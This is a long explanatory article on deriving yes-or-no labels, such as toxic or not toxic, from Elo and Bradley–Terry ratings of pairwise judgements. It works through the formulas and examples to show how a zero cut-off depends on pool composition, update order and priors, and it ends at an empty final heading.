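# Binary labels from Elo ratings of human pairwise judgements, and how they can mislead

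## Turning human comparisons into yes-or-no labels

In pairwise comparison, people look at two things at a time and say which has more of some quality. Psychologists have used the method for more than a century to measure qualities that no instrument can, such as how good a person's handwriting is. Researchers now use it to build datasets for machine learning. They ask people which of two online comments is more toxic, or which of two news sentences is more biased, and turn the answers into a score for each text. Often the score is an Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players. But many users of such data want a yes or no, so some researchers choose a cutoff and label every text rated above it yes and the rest no.

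### Two routes to a label

Suppose a researcher has five online comments and wants to label each one toxic or not toxic:

- A: "Thanks, this cleared things up for me."
- B: "I don't think the second figure is right."
- C: "Did you even read the article?"
- D: "Only an idiot would believe this."
- E: "Your kind should be driven out of this country."

Each comment is an *item*, and the five that the researcher rates together are the *pool*. Toxicity is the *construct*, the quality that the researcher asks people about. The people who answer are the *judges*, and the *label* is the final yes-or-no verdict.

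The most obvious method is a *direct vote*, in which the researcher asks three judges whether each comment is toxic and takes the majority answer. Suppose the judges, Ana, Ben and Carla, agree completely on how the comments rank by nastiness but differ over how nasty a comment must be before they call it "toxic". Ana says yes to C, D and E, Ben to D and E, and Carla only to E. By majority, D and E are toxic and the other three are not. If Ana is replaced by a judge with the same threshold as Carla, D loses its label by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their mind about any comment.

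On the other route, a judge sees two comments and says which is more toxic. The researcher never asks whether a comment is toxic. Each answer is a *comparison*, and the comment the judge picks "wins". The researcher divides the ten possible pairs of the five comments among Ana, Ben and Carla. Every comment starts with a *rating* of zero. A win raises the rating and a loss lowers it. A short formula sets the size of the change, which is larger for a surprising result than for an expected one. Since the judges agree on the order, E wins all four of its comparisons, D wins three, C two, B one and A none. The researcher then labels as toxic every comment with a rating above zero. D and E finish above zero, and A and B below it. C has two wins and two losses, and finishes so close to zero that a difference of a few points could change its label. This time the choice of third judge makes no difference,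 because the second Carla would have answered every pair the same way as Ana.

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, write that if every item starts at zero, the researcher can find its label "by simply checking the sign of its estimated rating". This rule is called the *zero cut-off* for short. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, apply the same rule to sentences from news articles, with large language models as the judges instead of people. They start every text at 1500, so their cut-off is 1500 instead of zero, which changes only the numbers. They put the cut-off there because they assume that a text ends above its starting value when the judges have more often found it the more biased of the two. The rule needs an assumption because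 nobody in either procedure has told the researcher where "toxic" or "biased" begins.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons

The main argument for the longer route comes from what happened to comment D. Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose a simple model of how a judge answers. On both routes, the judge weighs the features of a comment, such as its swear words or its tone, and forms an overall impression of how toxic it is. For a yes-or-no question, the judge then compares that impression with a private threshold for calling a comment "toxic", whereas for a comparison, the judge compares it with the impression of the other comment and does not use the threshold.

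People have different thresholds for calling a comment nasty, so a researcher who collects three votes per comment can't tell a nasty comment from a mild one that happened to be rated by three strict judges. Comparisons remove this source of variation from the answers. In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, the advantage of comparisons over votes grew as the judges' thresholds varied more.

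Narimanzadeh and colleagues borrow an example from Parikh and Grauman's work on image labelling. One photograph shows a person who is plainly smiling, another shows a person who is plainly not, and a third shows a person whose expression falls somewhere between. People hesitate over whether the third person is smiling, and they give different answers. But hardly anyone has trouble saying that the third person is smiling less than the first and more than the second. Psychologists have made a related point about ratings of people's performance at work and elsewhere. Someone who gives an absolute score often lacks a clear reference point, and a second item supplies one. Haak and Schaer think the difficulty applies to language models as well as to people, since any judge who scores a single text has to compare it with an imagined baseline.

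Pairwise judgements also have practical advantages. In work on search engines, people found it easier and faster to say which of two results was more relevant than to grade one result alone. But the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Five comments make ten pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so researchers with large pools usually collect judgements on only a sample of the pairs.

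The threshold argument holds for only one kind of disagreement. A judge who goes mainly by rude words may well call D more toxic than E, because D contains "idiot" and E contains no insult. Another judge, who cares about threats to whole groups, will call E far more toxic. The two disagree about what toxicity is, and comparing the comments side by side does not resolve this. Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat the weight a judge gives each feature as a separate source of subjectivity that affects both routes. Comparisons also add their own difficulty, because a judge may be unable to tell two similar comments apart.

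### From handwriting to chess to AI outputs

More than a decade before anyone had a theory of how to measure with paired comparisons, the psychologist Mabel Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, tested the technique against the older practice of having people put a whole series in order. Her subjects judged weights, specimens of handwriting, and propositions that they believed more or less firmly. These materials progress from weight, which can be checked with a pair of scales, to belief, which only the judge can assess.

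Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different days will not always give the same answer. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens seem. If one specimen of handwriting beats another 99 times in 100, the two must lie far apart in apparent excellence, whereas 55 wins in 100 puts them close together. With enough answers, a researcher can convert how often each specimen wins into distances along a scale.

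Thurstone's law was meant primarily for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He thought extending it to a group was probably safe for lifted weights, but less certain for handwriting or English composition. He wrote that this would do for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way" because its members liked or disliked particular features of a specimen. A crowd of strangers judging political comments is split in much this way. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone applied the law to people's preferences among nationalities, which he called "a rather severe test" of it.

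The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at a similar model through chess. In a paper dated to 1928 or 1929, he asked how to rate the players in a tournament where not everyone has played everyone else. He gave each player a single strength and made the chance of a win depend only on the strengths of the two opponents. Few people took this up. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and note that Thurstone's version, which uses a slightly different curve, usually gives very similar results in practice.

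Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed a rating system that a chess federation could run from month to month. It adjusts two players' ratings after their latest results without recalculating everyone else's, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the world federation in 1970. The form most people use today is the Bradley–Terry model with a running update.

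The same arithmetic can rate things other than people. Hamilton and colleagues list uses of the Bradley–Terry model for wines, fonts, universities, animal behaviour and schoolwork. *Measuring Human Assessed Complexity in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2018) applies Elo ratings to sonar images of varying complexity, on the grounds that no human could order a large set of images in one go. A larger, later example is *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed video. More than 15,000 people gave about 1.8 million answers, with at least ten for every pair of videos, and the researchers computed both Elo and Bradley–Terry scores from them.

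Ratings of AI outputs work the same way, except that the rating often belongs to the system that produced the output. In *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025), four human assessors, and separately the language model GPT-4, chose between images from different image generators in 3,370 pairs. The resulting scores rank the generators.

Most of these projects aim to rank items, or at most to estimate roughly how far apart two items are. For that purpose, zero can go anywhere on the scale. Thurstone said that the origin is arbitrary and suggested that the researcher pick one of the specimens and set its value to zero. A yes-or-no label, however, depends on which side of zero an item falls.

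### Where the labels end up

Labels of this kind are mostly used in machine learning, for two purposes. The first is training classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into classes. As Narimanzadeh and colleagues point out, developers tune toxicity classifiers to predict how the average person would assess a comment, so the classifiers' performance depends heavily on the labels. If comment C finishes three points above zero, "Did you even read the article?" is given to the classifier as an example of toxicity, just as E is, with nothing to indicate that C was a close call.

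Developers also use the labels to test classifiers. They compare a classifier's answers with the labels, which they treat as correct and call the *ground truth*. A classifier that passes C as harmless is then marked wrong. An error in one training label may have little effect among thousands of others, but an error in a test label counts against any classifier that gets the item right.

Researchers also use Elo ratings as a yardstick without splitting them into two classes. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), people picked the better of two annotations of the same passage, and the researchers used the Elo rankings to judge which automatic measures of similarity came closest to human opinion. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten reward models had learned human preferences.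 Reward models are AI models that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use to steer a chatbot towards answers that people prefer. The researchers compared the models' rankings with the ranking from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two entries drawn from Wikipedia and answer "Which do you rank higher?" The site had gathered about 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users. Christian and colleagues call its ranking a source of "ground-truth human preferences", though they add that the volunteers are unlikely to be representative. The models' rankings agreed with it only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

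Some researchers are uneasy about relying on comparisons alone or reducing them to two classes. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes an expert ground truth for the beauty of images, in which pairwise choices determine the order and the experts' scores for single images fix the scale. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), which presents a dataset of 26,670 videos with rankings of how pleasant they are to watch, calls sorting videos into "positive" and "negative" a "vast oversimplification". Its objection is that two classes lose detail, but the classes may also not mean what their names suggest.

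A small experiment by Narimanzadeh and colleagues illustrates the worry. They wanted to class 41 Twitter conversations related to climate change as controversial or not. Paid workers saw two conversations at a time and said which showed "a higher level of disagreement" among the participants, or that the two were level. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs, which gave 1,640 answers. The resulting ratings look sensible. A quarrel over whether masks work ranks first, and a conversation in which someone enjoys the snow in New York ranks next to last. A conversation about Starbucks and dairy milk ranks twentieth, almost exactly halfway down. Most people in it are pleased, and a few grumble about almond milk and the price of a latte.

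Workers were never asked whether the Starbucks conversation was controversial. Splitting the ratings at the middle still gives it a label, and people who download the labels see only a yes or a no. The same goes for comment C. If it is labelled "toxic", a reader can't tell from the label whether most people would call it toxic or whether its rating just ended a few points above the average of the five comments that happened to be in the pool.

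## How Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses

Elo updates ratings in two steps. Before each comparison, a formula predicts the result from the difference between the two items' ratings. Afterwards, a second formula adjusts both ratings based on the difference between the prediction and the judge's answer. The researcher chooses only a starting rating and one constant.

### The expected score and the update

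For any two items A and B, the forecast is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings just before the comparison. E_A is A's *expected score*, the chance that the judge picks A. B's expected score comes from the same formula with the ratings swapped, and the two add up to 1. If the ratings are equal, each item has an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions that make the scale easy to read. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

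Once the judge has answered, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is A's actual score, which is 1 if the judge picked A and 0 if the judge picked B. The bracket is therefore the difference between A's actual and expected scores. If A's expected score was 0.9, the difference is 0.1 after a win and −0.9 after a loss. K converts this difference into points and is the most that one comparison can move a rating. Boubdir and colleagues give the usual values in chess as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. People who rate pictures or texts often choose other values. *Preference Rating for Visual Stimuli Based on Elo Ratings* (Neumann, 2020), a software package for pictures that people have compared, starts every picture at 0 and sets K to 100 by default.

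### Three comparisons worked through

In another example, three new comments, again called A, B and C, all start at a rating of 0, and K is 32. The judges find A more toxic than B, then B more toxic than C, then A more toxic than C.

In the first comparison, A and B have equal ratings, so A's expected score is 0.5. A wins and gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, and B loses 16. The second comparison is between B and C, which is still at 0. B is 16 points behind, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(16/400)), or 0.477, and it gains 32 × 0.523 = 16.7 points by winning. The last comparison is between A, at +16.0, and C, at −16.7. A has an expected score of 0.547 and gains 14.5 points by winning.

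| Comparison | Winner's expected score | Points gained and lost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A beats B | 0.500 | 16.0 | +16.0 | −16.0 | 0 |
| B beats C | 0.477 | 16.7 | +16.0 | +0.7 | −16.7 |
| A beats C | 0.547 | 14.5 | +30.5 | +0.7 | −31.2 |

The three judgements are consistent, ranking A as the most toxic, then B, then C. B has one win and one loss, but the zero cut-off labels it "toxic" because its rating ends less than one point above zero. B lost 16 points when it was beaten by an equally rated opponent, then gained 16.7 by beating one rated slightly higher. B's final rating depends on the order of the judgements and on K. If K were 100, B would finish at +7.1 on the same three judgements.

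Both the preprint and the published version of the paper by Narimanzadeh and colleagues print the exponent in the Elo formula as R_A − R_B, with the sign reversed. This looks like a typesetting error, because they describe the correct system, in which fewer points change hands when the stronger side wins. If someone programs the formula as printed, the higher-rated item becomes the predicted loser, so it gains more from a win than it gives up in a loss, and any lead tends to grow. In the example, B would finish at −0.7 instead of +0.7 and lose its "toxic" label.

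### Ties, the fixed sum and repeated passes

Some researchers let judges call two items level, as Narimanzadeh and colleagues did with Twitter conversations. A tie usually counts as half a win, so S is 0.5 for both items. A tie between items with equal ratings therefore changes neither rating. If A is at +16 and B at −16, A's expected score is 0.546, so a tie lowers A's rating by about 1.5 points and raises B's by the same amount.

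When a tie counts as half a win for each comment, the Elo update is the same whether both comments are vile or both are harmless, a difference that matters for a yes-or-no label. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions, and offered "both bad" as a separate choice from "tie". Of 20,832 votes, 1,746 were ties and 587 were "both bad".

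The sum of all the ratings stays the same whatever the judge answers, as long as both items have the same K. The two actual scores add up to 1, and so do the two expected scores, so B's surprise, S_B − E_B, is A's surprise with the sign flipped. Multiplying both by the same K means that one item gains what the other loses, which is why each row in the table above adds up to zero. If the items have different values of K, the total can change. Suppose a newcomer with a K of 32 beats an established item with a K of 16 when both have the same rating. The newcomer gains 16 points and the other loses 8, so the total rises by 8. Chess federations can tolerate this, but a researcher who labels items by whether they are above or below the starting value needs the average to stay there.

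Researchers can also use the same comparisons more than once. Narimanzadeh and colleagues often found it helpful to go through the whole set several times, in a new random order each time, until the ratings reached an equilibrium. Neumann's package can instead compute a set of ratings for each of several random orders and report the average for each item.

Repeated passes over the same comparisons let the ratings move further from their starting values but add no evidence. If the three comparisons above are processed again in the same order, the ratings become A +57.0, B +1.3 and C −58.3. Further passes would not bring these ratings to an equilibrium, because A gains points from every comparison it is in and C loses points from each of its own.

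### Why the update works

The Elo update follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ. In this model, the log-odds that A beats B are θ_A − θ_B, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Elo's expected score is the same model in different units. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, converts it to Elo points.

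If A wins, the model's predicted probability of that result was E_A. A standard measure of the prediction's error is the *log loss*, −ln E_A, which is zero when E_A is 1 and grows without limit as E_A approaches zero. As θ_A increases, E_A rises at the rate E_A(1 − E_A), so the loss falls at the rate 1 − E_A. If A loses, the log loss is −ln(1 − E_A), which rises with θ_A at the rate E_A. In both cases, the slope of the loss with respect to θ_A is −(S_A − E_A).

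*Gradient descent* is the method of reducing a loss by repeatedly taking a small step down its slope. Here a step changes θ_A to

θ_A + η(S_A − E_A)

where η, the *learning rate*, sets the length of the step. Converted into Elo points, this is exactly the Elo update, with K equal to 173.7 times η. A K of 32 is a learning rate of about 0.18. The slope for θ_B has the opposite sign, which is why B moves by the same amount in the other direction. And since a lower log loss means a higher likelihood, each update is a step towards strengths that make the observed answers more probable.

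Elo's original version used a normal curve, as Thurstone did, instead of the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, so this justification does not apply to it. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that a true gradient step with the normal curve contains an extra factor that depends on the gap between the two ratings. Elo's formula leaves this factor out.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, where "stochastic" means that each step uses one comparison instead of all of them. It proves that if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, Elo estimates the strengths at a rate competitive with the best known methods. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses the same connection to gradient descent to show that even if the model is wrong, with enough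 data Elo's forecasts do almost as well on average as those from the best fixed set of Bradley–Terry strengths chosen in hindsight. This is only reassuring if that best set fits the answers reasonably well.

K can be read as a learning rate. A large K moves the ratings quickly but makes them fluctuate with the latest answers, while a small K gives steadier ratings but needs more comparisons. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that a researcher can choose K by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts results held back for testing.

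But as long as K stays fixed, the ratings never fully settle. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this both the benefit and the drawback of running updates in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The benefit is that ratings can follow changes in the things being rated. This is useful for chess players, who improve and decline, but less useful for labelling comments, because a comment's wording stays the same.

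### Fitting all the comparisons at once

When all the answers are already in, the researcher can skip the running update and look for the strengths that best explain the whole set. This is the *batch fit*. For any proposed strengths, the model gives each observed answer a probability. The researcher adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-likelihood,

sum over all comparisons of ln P(winner beats loser)

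and searches for the strengths that make it as large as possible. A tie enters as half a win for each side.

At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every item. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains that this means each item's actual number of wins must equal the sum of its expected scores. If a comment won 7 of its 10 comparisons, the fitted strengths must give it an expected total of 7 wins across those comparisons. The fitted strengths therefore depend only on which pairs the judges compared, how often they compared them, and how many times each item won. The dates and order of the comparisons have no effect.

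No general formula gives the strengths directly, so a computer finds them by repeated approximation. Zermelo described the first such procedure. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges it into a version that reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. This version works with π = e^θ and replaces each item's π in turn with a fraction. The numerator sums π_opponent / (π_item + π_opponent) over the item's wins, and the denominator sums 1 / (π_item + π_opponent) over its losses. The program cycles through the items until the values stop changing.

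The data fix only the differences between strengths, because adding the same number to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Software therefore needs a rule for placing the scale. Some programs set one reference item to zero, and others make the strengths sum to zero, as Elo ratings do when they all start at zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the second rule. They prove that it gives the smallest total variance in the estimated strengths, and show that a badly chosen reference item can spread its own uncertainty to all the others.

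### When the batch fit has no solution

The batch fit has no finite solution for the three-comparison example. A won both its comparisons, so its two expected scores would have to add up to 2, but each is below 1 as long as the strengths are finite. The program can always improve the fit by raising A's strength or lowering C's, so it never reaches a best value. Newman's version divides by zero at the first step because A has no losses to put in the denominator.

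Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a single best set of strengths exists if and only if each group has at least one win over the other, however we divide the items into two groups. *Ford's condition* is equivalent to saying that if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

In the example, no arrow leads to A, so the batch fit has no solution and A's rating rises toward infinity. If the judges made one more comparison and C unexpectedly beat A, there would be a route from A to B to C and back to A. The batch fit would then have a solution, with A at about +73 Elo points, B at 0 and C at −73.

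Wu and colleagues describe two ways the condition can fail. Either the judges never compared one group of items with the rest, so the data contain no information about the gap between them, or they did compare them and one group never won. The second can happen because the judges agree too much. In the earlier example with five comments, Ana, Ben and Carla agreed on the order of every pair, so the batch fit would fail there too. Hamilton and Tawn say that items which win or lose all their comparisons are common in educational assessment, where there are many pieces of work and relatively few judgements on each.

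The usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme strengths. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows the common practice for rankings of AI models and subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood. Once A is far enough ahead, raising its strength further makes its two wins only slightly more probable, and the increase in the penalty outweighs that gain, so the fit has a finite maximum.

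In Bayesian terms, a penalty is a *prior*, an assumption about which strengths are plausible before seeing any answers. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts built by AI models, uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 800 Elo points. Newman prefers a prior under which every chance of beating an average item, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. This has the same effect as giving each item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. Hamilton and Tawn test a weaker version, with a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss. They also describe the most common method in educational assessment, which adjusts the win counts. By default, it subtracts 0.3 wins from an item that won every comparison and adds 0.3 wins to an item that lost every comparison.

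All of these give the three-comparison example a solution, but the solutions are far apart:

| Remedy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.01 times the squared strengths | +497 | 0 | −497 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 800 points | +391 | 0 | −391 |
| Quarter of a win and of a loss against an average item | +305 | 0 | −305 |
| Win counts shrunk by up to 0.3 | +216 | 0 | −216 |
| One win and one loss against an average item | +158 | 0 | −158 |

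With so few comparisons, the distance between A and C comes mostly from the remedy, so it is weak evidence of how much they differ. Hamilton and Tawn complain that the literature on educational assessment is "frustratingly unclear" about which penalties researchers used, if any. With more comparisons per item, the choice of remedy usually matters less.

B's rating does not depend on the remedy. B beat C and lost to A, and its fitted rating is 0, exactly halfway between theirs. Because 0 is not above the cut-off, B is now labelled "not toxic", although the running update labelled it "toxic" from the same three answers.

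### "Elo" scores that are batch fits

Many of the scores that researchers published as "Elo" in 2025 and 2026 come from a batch fit, which uses all the comparisons at once. Zhao and colleagues say they use the Bradley–Terry model for "Elo rating estimation", and explain that the standard running update can be sensitive to the order of comparisons. They follow Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two AI models. Its operator, now called LMArena, has published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, which also fits a Bradley–Terry model this way.

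In such work, "Elo" refers to the scale of the ratings. *HEART* (2026), which compares people and language models at giving emotional support, fits Bradley–Terry strengths, subtracts their average, multiplies by 400/ln 10 and adds 1500. The results look like chess ratings, but no rating was updated after a comparison. *GenArena* (2026), which ranks image generators, says it uses the "Elo rating system" but finds the ratings by maximum likelihood. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) distinguishes Elo from Bradley–Terry. It first computes running Elo ratings, then adds a Bradley–Terry fit because the running ratings depend on the order of the match-ups.

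A reader therefore can't tell from the name alone which method produced a set of ratings. A stated value of K usually indicates the running update, while a mention of maximum likelihood, logistic regression or a penalty usually indicates a batch fit. The choice of method can decide the label for an item as close to the cutoff as B.

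## What a cut-off at zero means

In the three-comment example, the choice between a running update and a batch fit decided B's label. Whichever method produces the rating, a researcher who uses the zero cut-off needs a reason to think that toxicity begins at zero. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Every comment starts with a rating of zero.
2. In each comparison, one comment gains exactly as many points as the other loses.
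3. The pool's average therefore stays at zero, and a comment with a positive rating is above average.
4. The ratings reflect how toxic people, on average, find each comment.
5. A comment that is more toxic than the pool's average is toxic.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues state the arithmetic about the average and then move directly to the label. A researcher can collect more answers to test whether the ratings reflect people's opinions, which depends on the judges, the model and the number of comparisons. But more comparisons can't test the step from "more toxic than average" to "toxic", because that step is a claim about what "toxic" means.

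### The average comment

In the model, zero is the rating of a hypothetical item that is exactly average. Narimanzadeh and colleagues point out that an item's rating corresponds to its chance of beating this average item. A comment rated −30, for example, would beat the average comment 46% of the time. The average comment is hypothetical because the pool may contain nothing close to it.

The right number for the cut-off depends on where the ratings start. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), language models choose between 229 acts two at a time, and every act starts at 1000, so the equivalent of a zero cut-off would be 1000.

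The average rating stays at the starting value only if both items in a comparison have the same K. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes a version of Elo in which an item's K depends on how many comparisons it has had, so a newcomer and an established item can have different values. In the earlier chess example, the newcomer's win added 8 points to the total. Fifty such wins would raise the average of a pool of 20 comments to +20. A comment at +10 would then count as toxic even though it was below average.

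The drift is upward if the late arrivals tend to be more toxic than their starting rating implies, because they keep gaining more points than their opponents lose. The researcher can correct the drift by subtracting the actual average from every rating before looking at the signs. A batch fit with strengths that sum to zero doesn't have this problem.

### From "above average" to "toxic"

Since only the differences between ratings affect the chances of winning, the model predicts the same answers even if every comment in the pool becomes 500 points more toxic. Vojnović and Yun (2017) note in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* that this holds for a family of models, including Bradley–Terry, that add random noise to each item's strength and pick the item with the highest total as the winner.

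One pool of five comments might run from a warm thank-you to a curt correction, and another from a crude insult to a death threat. If the gaps in toxicity between comments are the same in both pools, the model predicts the same pattern of wins, and therefore the same ratings and labels. The curt correction is then labelled "toxic" and the crude insult "not toxic". No number of comparisons within each pool would show how far apart the two pools are.

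Thurstone repeated in *The Measurement of Value* that the origin of such a scale is arbitrary. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) explains that a person's preference for one item over another doesn't show whether either is attractive.

Elo ratings had the same limit in a study of which characteristics matter most in preparing veterinary students for clinical training in the workplace. Participants in group interviews had already identified every characteristic on the list as at least somewhat important. *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* warns that a characteristic is not unimportant just because it is rated lowest, and that the ratings "cannot be attributed to a label". This was not a problem for the researchers, who were interested in relative importance. But a cut-off at zero would have labelled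 the lower-rated characteristics unimportant, contradicting the interviews.

The missing premise has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from anchors, which are items whose status other evidence has settled.

### Every pool gets both labels

If the ratings add up to zero and are not all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. A cut-off at zero will therefore label some comments toxic even if all thousand are thank-you notes, and some harmless even if all are death threats. If the ratings are spread fairly evenly on both sides of the average, about half the comments will have positive ratings.

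The share of positive labels therefore doesn't measure how common toxicity is. A researcher who found that 48% of comments on an extremist forum were "toxic" could get a similar figure from a knitting forum.

Suppose most people would call 50 of the 1,000 comments in a pool toxic, and the ratings put every comment in the right order, with half of them above zero. A cut-off at zero labels 500 comments toxic, including all 50 toxic ones and 450 harmless ones, so only one positive label in ten is right. If 900 comments were toxic instead, every positive label would be right, but 400 toxic comments would be labelled harmless. Since the order is correct in both pools, all the errors come from the position of the cut-off.

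A researcher who tried to avoid this by building a pool in which half the comments are toxic would first have to know which comments are toxic, which is what the labels were supposed to establish.

### Other comments can change a label

A comment's label also depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose 100 comments have ratings that average 0, and the researcher adds 100 milder ones that average −200 on the same scale. The average of all 200 is −100. Once judges have compared enough of the new comments with the old ones, the ratings shift so that this average becomes 0, and every original comment ends up 100 points higher. A comment at −60 moves to +40, and every other original comment between −100 and 0 also turns positive, although nobody has changed their mind about any of them.

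In the running update, new comments enter at zero. That is too high for such mild comments, so they lose more often than their ratings predict, and the points they lose go to the older comments.

How many labels change depends on how many comments are rated near zero. In simulations, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos draw items' true values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. If the original 100 ratings had that spread, about 19 would turn positive. Adding 100 comments that averaged +200 would instead remove the "toxic" label from about 19 of the original comments.

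Adding *m* items with an average of *d* to *n* items with an average of zero moves the cut-off by *md*/(*n* + *m*) points on the old scale. For example, adding 25 comments averaging −200 to 100 comments would lower it by 40 points and change about eight labels.

Someone has to decide what goes into the pool, often with a keyword search. For their experiment on controversial conversations, Narimanzadeh and colleagues sampled from Twitter conversations with at least three users whose first post contained one of 13 keywords or 36 hashtags associated with climate science, climate action or climate scepticism. They excluded posts containing "political climate" or "precip:", which is common in weather reports.

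The conversation about snow in New York still got into the pool, apparently because its author mentions spending two years in "a tropical climate". If the researchers had also excluded "tropical climate", the pool would have lost one of its calmest conversations and its average would have risen. Enough exclusions like this could move a conversation from just above zero, such as one about the price of a latte, to below it.

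Sumpter (2023), in *Precision at the indistinguishability threshold*, describes a related problem with classifiers based on logistic regression, where a score of zero means a 50% chance of being positive. Sumpter created artificial data with 1,000 positive cases and 1,000 negative cases that overlapped with them to varying degrees, then added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 negative cases that were easy to recognise. The easy cases shift the scores, so a cut-off at zero leads to more errors. Sumpter blames this on "the arbitrary choice" of zero and not on the unbalanced data. Sumpter argues that in medical screening, the number of people without a condition should not affect how a doctor decides that someone probably has it.

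Adding mild comments to an Elo pool makes the other comments more likely to be labelled positive, whereas adding negative cases to a logistic classifier's training data raises the evidence needed for a positive label. The classifier's shift is easier to defend, because a doubtful case is more likely to be negative when the condition is rare, while a hundred extra thank-you notes are no evidence that a borderline comment is toxic.

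### Mean, median and win rate

"Above average" could mean above the mean, above the median, or more likely than not to beat another comment from the pool. These are nearly equivalent in a symmetrical pool, but many pools are not symmetrical.

Suppose a forum has 100 comments. Ten are vicious, with ratings of +450, 40 are slightly snappy, at −25, and 50 are polite, at −70. The ratings add up to zero, so a cut-off at zero is a cut-off at the mean, and it labels only the ten vicious comments toxic. A cut-off at the median labels the top 50 toxic, including all 40 snappy ones. If every rating had the opposite sign, the mean would give 90 positive labels and the median would still give 50.

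Narimanzadeh and colleagues write that ratings "can then be binarized by rank", which suggests a cut-off at a position in the order, such as the median. Elsewhere they split the ratings by sign, which puts the cut-off at the mean. The choice hardly matters in their simulations because they draw the items' true ratings from a normal distribution, whose mean and median are the same.

The sign of a rating can also disagree with the item's win rate. Suppose five comments have these ratings, and judges compare every pair equally often:

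| Comment | Rating | Expected share of wins | Zero cut-off | More than half of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +630 | 99% | toxic | toxic |
| B | −30 | 55% | not toxic | toxic |
| C, D and E | −200 each | 32% each | not toxic | not toxic |

B leads C, D and E by 170 points, so it should beat each of them about 73% of the time. It should beat A only about 2% of the time. Averaged over its four opponents, B wins about 55% of its comparisons, yet its rating is below zero. This is a counterexample to Haak and Schaer's assumption that an item ends above its starting value when judges pick it more often than not. Splitting at the median would label B toxic, since the median rating is −200.

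The disagreement arises because the chance of winning levels off as a lead grows. When A is already almost certain to win, another 100 points hardly change its share of wins, but they raise the pool's mean as much as any other 100 points.

B's label therefore depends on how far ahead A is. A leads B by 660 points and should win about 98 in 100 comparisons between them. If A's lead were less than 510 points, which corresponds to about 95 wins in 100, and the gaps among the other four comments stayed the same, B would be above the mean and labelled toxic. Few projects collect enough answers to distinguish a 98% win rate from a 95% one. At either rate, A would most likely win all ten of ten comparisons with B. If A never loses to any comment, its lead in a batch fit comes mostly from the penalty on extreme strengths, so B's label could depend on how that penalty is set.

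*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) makes a strong case for using ratings rather than win counts as measurements. It explains that win counts usually put items in the right order but don't capture how far apart they are, and it cites research in which scaled scores matched people's direct ratings better than counts did. Counts also become hard to interpret when judges have compared only some of the pairs. But when ratings are turned into yes-or-no labels, the information about distance allows one extreme comment to push another below the line. Counting wins would avoid that, but the labels would still depend on the pool, because B can win 55% of its comparisons only if there are milder comments for it to beat.

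### The average as a target

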